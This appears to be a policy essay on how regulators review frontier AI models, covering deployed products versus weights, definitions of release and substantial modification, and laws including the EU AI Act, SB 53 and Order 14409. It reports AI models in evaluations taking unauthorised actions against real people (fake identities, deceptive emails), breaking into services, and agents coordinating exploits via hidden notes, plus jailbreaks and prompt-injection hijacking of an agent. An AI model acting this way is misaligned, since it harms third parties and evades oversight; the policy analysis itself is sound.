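Companies edit prompts too often for a regulator to approve each version. xAI changed one part of Grok's prompt twice in three days in July 2025, and the second change was an attempt to stop the harm. If xAI had needed permission for the second change, the original line would have stayed in place longer. Companies also test different prompts on different users at the same time, so there may not be one current version to approve.

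Business customers further complicate the review because they write their own prompts and choose their own tools. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reported a score of 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5 and its own scaffold. ARC Prize lists Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent. The higher score is self-reported, and the two results may come from different sets of games, but the gap suggests that customers can build products far more capable than the one a reviewer saw.

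A regulator could review those customers too, but there are many of them, and most are building something harmless. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who favour voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before directly regulating the companies that build on its models. Some of the developer's controls also apply to customers' products. For example, when a customer's software calls a model on the developer's servers, the developer can run its classifiers whatever the customer's prompt says.

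This doesn't work once the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the system prompt and filters and train away the refusals. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but that controls on an outside platform can persist. For example, a cloud company that hosts an open model can check accounts and filter requests. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can avoid both.

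*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives an example of what an outsider can build from published weights. Frieder started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on limited hardware, Frieder removed some of its "experts" (parts of the network that handle only some of the tokens), stored the others at three bits per number and trained the compressed model to limit the loss in performance. The system let agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts while they played. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

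The weights in that system came from the Qwen project and the agent software came from OpenAI's Codex, so neither developer's product review would have covered the combination. A review of the developer's own hosted version is still useful to its users. For the public release, a reviewer would do better to remove the refusals, put the weights in the strongest scaffold available and assume that someone else will do the same.

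### Approving limits instead of exact text

For products that stay on a company's servers, a reviewer can approve limits on the configuration and leave the company free to make changes within them. In a similar way, an aircraft's crew plans each flight within the approved operating limitations without asking the FAA. For an AI product, the limits could cover:

- which weights the product may use, including any model that a router or fallback can select
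- which classifiers must run, and which customers may have them turned off
- the tools, thinking effort and number of attempts that users can get
- the minimum results on a set of safety tests, which the company reruns after each change.

With such limits, a company could rewrite its prompt every day. The last limit is the most useful because it applies to behaviour and doesn't depend on anyone judging the prompt's wording. Suppose the product may answer no more than 1 per cent of a certain kind of harmful request. If the company draws 300 such requests at random from a large hidden set and the product answers none of them, it can be about 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit. Software could run this check in minutes. The hidden set would need regular replacement, and the result would hold only for requests like those in the set, while determined attackers would write different ones.

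Grok's two incidents are a useful test of the idea. In May, an employee or someone else with access bypassed the existing review, and a written limit would have been just as easy to bypass. The limit would have helped only if xAI's servers blocked any prompt that hadn't passed the checks. In July, the instruction to reflect the tone of a post would probably have passed a review of its wording, because it looks harmless. Sending the bot extremist posts and reading its replies would have been much more likely to catch the problem. That test would have to be run after changes to the surrounding code as well as after edits to the prompt.

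Settings can also interact. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the thinking effort moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points on the standard setup but by only about 3 on the adapted one. A reviewer who tested thinking effort only on the adapted setup would have concluded that it hardly mattered. But trying every combination is expensive. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's comparison cost about $360,000 for one model on one benchmark.

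Testing only the two ends of a range isn't safe either, since Astra's lowest standard score came at low effort rather than at none. A practical compromise would be to test the strongest settings available to users, the most common ones and a random sample of the others. The company could then withhold any untested combination until it had tested it.

A developer could also set limits on customers as a condition of access. For instance, it might let an agent run code only inside a sandbox, or allow long unsupervised tasks only for vetted accounts. It can enforce some limits on its own servers, such as a cap on how long a task runs. But it usually can't see whether a customer's sandbox is secure, so it would have to rely on an audit or the customer's word.

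### The product under the three tests

Tests of the deployed product predict ordinary users' experience better than tests of the weights alone, because they include the prompt, filters and tools. Their predictions are good for the tested configuration and become less reliable as the company changes it. They are a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights or what a customer could do with a better scaffold.

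Matching a deployed product is harder than matching weights because the product has more parts. The company could sign a list of hashes covering the weights, the prompt, the classifiers, the router and the settings. The list would also need to cover the code that assembles the model's input, since that is where xAI located the fault in July. Even then, an outsider with one login would see only one version of the product, because safeguards can differ between accounts.

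Ansari surveys twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules while a model is in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready only if the company cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Outsiders noticed the changes to Grok quickly because its replies were public, whereas most conversations with AI products are private. A monitor that sends the same prompts every hour would flag many harmless updates and could miss a change that affects only certain accounts. For most products, the best evidence of a change would be the company's own log of what it altered, when and for which users. xAI dated the May edit to about 3:15 a.m., so it presumably had some record of this kind.

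## The moment of release and what reviewers are given

Reviewers can't keep testing a product for as long as people use it, so most laws and proposals tie the main review to release. But a frontier model usually reaches people in stages, and a rule has to specify which stage counts as release.

A company's staff use the model first, often to write code or to help develop its successor. Outside evaluators may get access next, followed by selected partners, such as the cyberdefenders who received Mythos 5. The company then releases a public preview before making the model generally available, and some companies also publish the weights. Reviewers who start when staff first use the model will probably get a snapshot that is still in training and has few safeguards, while those who start just before general availability can test something close to the deployed product. If the company is about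 to publish the weights, reviewers have to consider what strangers could do with them.

### Three definitions of release

Under the EU's AI Act, many of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so a free preview can count. According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), purely internal use generally doesn't count unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. That exception could be large. For example, if a model writes most of the code for a company's products, a regulator might argue that it is essential to them.

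Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Giving CAISI the model to test is therefore not deployment, but giving it to a bank to find flaws in the bank's own software is. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and again for a "substantially modified" version. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

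Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not define release. It gives the government a period of access before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the relevant event is that planned release, which comes before the public launch.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model internally | Usually doesn't count | Doesn't count, but large developers report on the risks | Doesn't count, but a developer can ask whether the model is covered |
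| Selected partners use it in their own work | Probably counts if any of them are in the EU | Counts | Counts, and the government's access comes before it |
| The public gets a preview or full access | Counts if people in the EU can use it | Counts | Has no separate role |
| The developer publishes the weights | Counts if it is part of a commercial activity | Counts | The order makes no exception, but the later framework reportedly does |

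California's vetoed SB 1047 went further on internal use. It would have required developers to assess a covered model before using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, a developer would have needed to complete the assessment before its staff used the model to write ordinary software.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order appeared in the Federal Register as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a voluntary framework with three parts:

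1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners.

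Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber abilities. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

The order is also vague about what the developer hands over. "Access" could mean a copy of the weights, a session on the developer's machines or an ordinary login, with or without safeguards. Thirty days is a maximum, so a much shorter period would also comply. The government may designate a model that is still under development, so the version it later receives could differ from the one it judged. The order has no procedure for comparing the two.

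The threshold is classified too. Companies have been asking for early clarity about models in development, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and foreign governments could learn what worries US officials. But a secret threshold makes planning harder, because a company can't tell on its own whether a model is close to it.

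The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Combining the two roles isn't unusual, since the FAA also sets standards and finds whether aircraft meet them. But the FAA's standards are public, so manufacturers can design to them and outsiders can challenge a finding. Outside assessors would matter more for AI models because so few people can see the standard.

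The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance for a model. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without Congress or existing statutory authority, and the order invokes no such authority.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The White House decided not to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders know about it mainly from anonymous accounts.

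The fullest of these is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). According to its sources, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

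Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early checkpoints. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix anything serious. The limit on employees' access could help if it also stopped them from training the model further, much as the FAA bars changes to an aircraft between the conformity check and the test. None of the published accounts gives that as the purpose, though, and a complete ban on access would also stop staff from fixing problems or helping the reviewers.

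The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It reportedly has a clause ruling out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

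One defence of the exemption is that open models are still less capable than the best closed ones. Another is that many of the strongest open models come from China, and a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach their developers, as a lobbyist argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Neither defence would apply to an American company about to publish weights that matched the best closed models. A review before release would be most valuable in that case, because the company could not withdraw the model afterwards.

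Once open weights are public, the government can test them without anyone's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The DeepSeek figure is for the downloaded weights, and DeepSeek's own app, with its own filters, might have refused more requests.

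### What CAISI and the UK institute receive

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets access to models through agreements with companies. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified environments and cover assessments after deployment.

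The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't break it down by model, version or date. If all 40 were short tests on versions with reduced refusals, they would reveal little about the safeguards customers encounter.

CAISI sometimes tests whole products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A reviewer with only the weights could not have found these flaws, which were in the software around the model.

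The public now learns less about this work. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it has the agencies consult NIST's director. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

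By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This matters for the quality of the review because, unless CAISSI publishes which version it tested and what it found, nobody outside government can check whether the result applies to the released model.

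The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. Companies give it access voluntarily, and what they provide varies: a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a brief look at Fable 5's safeguards, or versions with some protections off. In cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the institute gave models internet access and turned off key cyber-safety classifiers. Nolan reports that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and manipulated the maintainers of software projects. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

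Turning off the classifiers was a sensible way to measure what the models could do, but it removed a protection that might have stopped them. Meta had a similar problem when Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured an evaluation and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service. A reviewer who asks for a model without safeguards therefore needs a secure place to run it, and a government that demands many such versions could itself create risks.

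### The EU's powers and China's filings

The European Commission's AI Office can require access that CAISI has to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine a provider that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

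This power lets the Commission investigate models but doesn't require it to test each one before release. Article 92 could give it access to almost any of the objects discussed so far, but the Commission usually reviews the company's description of its model. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, although in some circumstances they may send the full report up to 15 business days later.

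China reviews something closer to the deployed product. Under its interim measures on generative AI (2023), a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service it offers the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

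The filing typically includes a self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. A 2024 technical document details the self-assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

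A service could therefore pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. This may be reasonable for political content, where the regulator seems to care mostly about what ordinary users see. It would be a poor standard for biological weapons, where one useful answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause harm. But the Chinese process specifies the tested object more fully than Order 14409 does, since officials see the service's rules and blocked terms as well as its answers.

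### What other proposals would hand over

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a system without taking part, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rule. On request, it would have to supply whatever the programme needed, which could include:

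- the underlying code
- the training data
- the weights
- the interface or other implementation of the system
- detailed information on training and architecture.

That covers nearly every candidate except the developer as an organisation. A reviewer could rebuild the product, remove its safeguards and compare the two versions. The government would also hold several companies' weights, which spies would want. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use the system internally for as long as it liked.

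The James Madison Institute endorses a less demanding proposal from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would voluntarily give CAISI access, a few weeks before launch, to any model that can do something materially new. This would require no new law and would spare most routine updates, but the companies would decide which capabilities are new. Dropping the 10^26 threshold helps cover small but capable models such as o1-mini.

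Among other proposals in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led framework, according to Nolan. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft that appeared at about the same time as the order would create a federal governance framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If SB 53 were among those laws, California's definition of deployment would stop applying while the federal government was relying on a framework with no public definition of the term.

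### The export-control directive on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the ban, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

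If that account of the trigger is right, the government responded to a weakness in one product by restricting two. A jailbreak matters for Fable 5 because its safeguards are supposed to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. It matters much less for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for vetted defenders. Restricting both makes more sense if officials saw the weights the two products share as the thing to restrict, or if they doubted the vetting.

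The legal basis was awkward too. In US export rules, "release" means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, for example by letting them inspect it, rather than launching a product. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that answers a model hasn't yet written provide at most potential access, which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said is not a release. The bureau could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

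Two weeks later, the government intervened at an earlier stage, before general release. OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and at their request it launched the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The limits ended on 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Under the wording of Order 14409, the launch to partners would have been the release, but officials treated general availability as the event that needed their attention.

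Critics said this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of the limited launch, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later added that the action against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every other developer. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had received any approval, saying it didn't need permission. Both sides have a point. The order grants no power to require permission, but refusing the request would have been risky for a company that had just watched a competitor lose its main product.

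Acting after release causes problems that an earlier review could avoid. Customers lost a product they had started to build on, and anyone who had found the jailbreak had already had three days to use it. The directive worked only because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled.

### Whether release is already too late

For some risks, even a review before partner access comes late. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers months before any customer sees it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies could use unreleased systems to speed up their own AI research, so capabilities might advance quickly without outsiders noticing.

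OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is an example of harm before release. OpenAI researchers traced it to early May 2026, when agents involved in evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks. Nolan recounts that the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which they came to use to share partial exploits and divide up work. A review 30 days before launch could easily have started after these events. A review that began only when staff adopted the model for everyday work might also have missed them, because the trouble arose during testing.

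The main objection to an earlier review is the cost and delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release threaten to slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Reviewing internal versions could slow the companies more, because there are many more internal versions than released ones. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and two further versions by the end of November. A full 30-day wait for each of the two later versions would have taken about two of those months, not counting any wait for the snapshots that staff used along the way. Customers would also learn little from internal reviews about the version they eventually get.

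These costs are a good argument against making every internal version wait for approval, but a much weaker one against a short check that doesn't stop work. Before staff start using a model widely, the company could record the model's hash, send a reviewer the results of its dangerous-capability tests and describe what the model can access. The reviewer could run a few tests on the company's machines and ask for a pause only if something looked wrong. The fuller review of the product would still come before release.

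SB 53 already contains a possible trigger. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Counting the employees who use a model would miss one that runs thousands of agents for a small team. A better measure might be whether the model can change the company's production code, its security systems or the training of the next model.

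## When a changed model counts as a new one

A pre-release review covers the model as it was when it was tested. The developer then keeps training the model, rewrites its prompts and gives it new tools, and other companies may fine-tune it. At some point, these changes mean the earlier review no longer applies.

Changing a model raises the questions of who is now responsible for it and whether the old test results are still good evidence about it. These questions are easy to confuse, but a company can remain responsible for a model whose test results are badly out of date. The EU handles the two questions with separate rules, while California and New York mostly let the developer decide when a change matters.

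### Four possible answers

An earlier review could go on applying to a changed model for as long as:

- **the file is the same.** Any change to the hash ends the review.
- **the training lineage is the same.** The review covers everything that descends from one pre-training run.
- **further training stays below a compute limit.** The limit can be a fixed number of operations or a share of the original training.
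- **ability and behaviour haven't changed materially.** The review lasts until tests, or experience with users, show an important difference.

Rules based on the file, lineage or compute are appealing because a reviewer can apply them without knowing how the changed model behaves. But a file-based rule would count a harmlessly compressed model as new, and a lineage-based rule would not count a model as new even after a year of reinforcement learning. A compute limit measures how much compute a company used, which is only loosely related to what that compute achieved. A rule based on behavior covers what a reviewer cares about, but it depends on someone having thought to test for the right change.

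### The EU's definition of one model

Developers merge, compress and distil models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. The European Commission gives this as its reason for defining a model broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, before or after release. All five K2 experts, the merged flagship and its compressed builds would therefore count as one model.

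This is the lineage answer, restricted to one company. The provider doesn't have to restart its paperwork with every update, but it must keep the technical documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously for as long as the model exists.

Training compute used after release also counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total then passes 10^25, and the company must notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should watch for this throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider that has persuaded the Commission to exempt a model must notify it again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially.

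Some cases remain unclear. A developer can make a small model by cutting down a large one and training what is left, or by pre-training a new network on the large model's answers. The first model seems to belong to the large model's lifecycle and the second seems to start its own, although users might not notice any difference between them. Outsiders usually can't check a model's lineage. They can't tell from the version numbers, for example, whether Claude Fable 5.2 came from the same pre-training run as 5.1.

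### When another company becomes the provider

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicative test of whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore apply to people who modify large models after much less training data than to people who modify small ones. For ordinary training on text, a third of the original compute means about a third as many tokens as the original developer used, which can be trillions. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the test as forward-looking.

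If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 3 × 10^25 therefore counts as the provider of the modified model only if it can't determine the original figure, since knowing it would raise the limit to 10^25. Original developers could spare some of their customers a provider's obligations by publishing the figure.

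Becoming the provider matters most when the original model has systemic risk. The modifier only has to document the modification, but it must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission explains in its FAQ that the high threshold keeps most fine-tuning outside these obligations, so that developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork.

The guidelines also don't set a general rule for who counts as the modifier, so this is decided case by case. Control over the weights may be an important factor. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer may count as the modifier.

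The rule is a reasonable way to assign responsibility. The Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications using more than a third of the original compute will change the risk, which suggests that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. But the rule doesn't settle whether the old test results still hold. Someone who modifies a model using a hundredth of that compute doesn't take on a provider's duties, even if the modification removes every refusal.

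### Updates to the Model Report

Defining a model so broadly would be far too lenient if one review lasted for the whole lifecycle. For companies that sign the EU's code of practice, continuing duties make up for this. The Model Report that signatories send the AI Office before release has to justify treating the model's systemic risks as acceptable. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, make that justification the thing to protect. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Their examples are:

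- a condition has come true that the company listed beforehand as one that would undermine its reasoning
- the model's capabilities, propensities or "affordances" change materially, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more inference compute
- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one
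- better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

This is close to the fourth answer. It covers changes that don't affect the weights, such as new tools, and even cases where nobody has changed anything. The advance list of conditions is especially useful because it records which assumptions the review depended on, which is the kind of record Boeing's assessment of MCAS needed.

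Before the company offers a model it has deliberately changed on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If something else triggers the update, the company has a "reasonable" time to finish them after it learns of the problem. It must send the AI Office the updated report, with a changelog, within five business days of approving it internally.

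Two further duties help catch changes that nobody flagged. Signatories run lighter tests throughout the lifecycle at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of compute or a wider group of users. They also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the update for a model if its capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

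That last exception also reduces the work on sibling models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

The main weakness is that the company decides whether a change is material. Reactor operators also make that judgement themselves, but their regulator gets a regular summary. Signatories keep records of key decisions and produce them if the AI Office asks. A regular list of the changes they judged too small to matter would make bad judgements much easier to spot.

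### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) doesn't define "substantially modified", the phrase that determines when a developer has to publish a new transparency report. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain in their safety frameworks how they apply the phrase. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they apply the phrase.

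It is also unclear which parts of a product can be "modified" in this sense. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with enough computation, which suggests only a change to the weights counts. But the act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its inputs, and a regulator could argue that such a system includes the prompt and the filters. If so, removing a cybersecurity classifier could be a substantial modification even if the weights stay the same.

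Nobody in the state government has a clear mandate to settle this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature. The department's yearly review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

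New York lawmakers copied the test when they rewrote the state's RAISE Act to mirror SB 53, including the transparency report for substantially modified models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). As under SB 53, large developers will have to explain how they decide when a modification is big enough to count as substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

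A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. California has no equivalent. The New York office could define a substantial modification, and companies that sell in both states would probably apply its definition everywhere.

### How companies apply the phrase

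Developers seem to publish a new report when they give a model a new name. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a modest change in version number, its own system card. The safeguards described in the card build on those for earlier Codex products. This practice works well for named releases but does not cover updates that keep the old name.

The companies' documents don't add much precision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its official framework under SB 53, lists events that might lead OpenAI to update a report. But it doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified", and the list applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act. A strict regulator might find that this falls short of California's requirements, though OpenAI could answer that the same triggers serve both laws. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier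 AI Act* (2025) proposes that a federal law should require developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", again without a threshold.

Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model. OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

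The argument was about safeguards, but the same could happen with modifications. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a vague definition of "substantially modified" is safer for a company than a precise one that critics could hold it to. If New York's office writes a rule, the rule will remove much of the incentive to be vague.

### Triggers in company safety frameworks

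Companies once committed to numerical thresholds for when to test a model again. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Several early policies used "effective compute" to decide when the next round of tests was due. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a new technique halves the computation needed for the same performance, each operation counts double.

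| Policy | When the company planned to test again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a sixfold rise in effective compute, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated |

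The time limits were meant to catch gains that a compute multiple would miss, such as better scaffolds. They were crude, since six months could bring almost no progress or several new training methods. Effective compute was also hard to estimate, because a technique may save a lot of computation on mathematics and very little on writing.

Newer policies rely more on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to updated models with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. It also applies when the company changes how it deploys a model in a way that makes its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. An unexpected increase can trigger a review only if somebody runs enough tests to notice it.

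OpenAI's framework of May 2026 follows the EU code's list closely but is looser in several places:

| Subject | EU code of practice | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month update | The company sends one unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides whether one is necessary |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed | Capabilities haven't "materially" changed |
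| New uses and integrations | They change materially | They materially increase risk |
| Lighter tests | Signatories run them at chosen trigger points | OpenAI "may" run them "from time to time" |

The second row could matter a lot. "Propensities" are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model that becomes more deceptive without becoming more capable has changed under the code's wording, but it could qualify for the exception under OpenAI's. The public framework summarizes a fuller document that the AI Office can see, and that document may be stricter.

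Anthropic has moved away from reviewing one model at a time. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models and which it planned to publish every three to six months. Anthropic says the reports cover how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together at the time of publication. This makes it less important to decide whether version 5.2 is a new model, because the next report covers it either way. But Anthropic releases versions so quickly that a version could be in use for much of its life before a report discusses it.

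The closer a model is to a dangerous threshold, the smaller the change that should trigger new tests. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. A 5 per cent improvement is unimportant in a model far below a threshold but quite important in one just under it. None of the old compute multiples depended on how close a model was to a threshold.

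### One model and four changes

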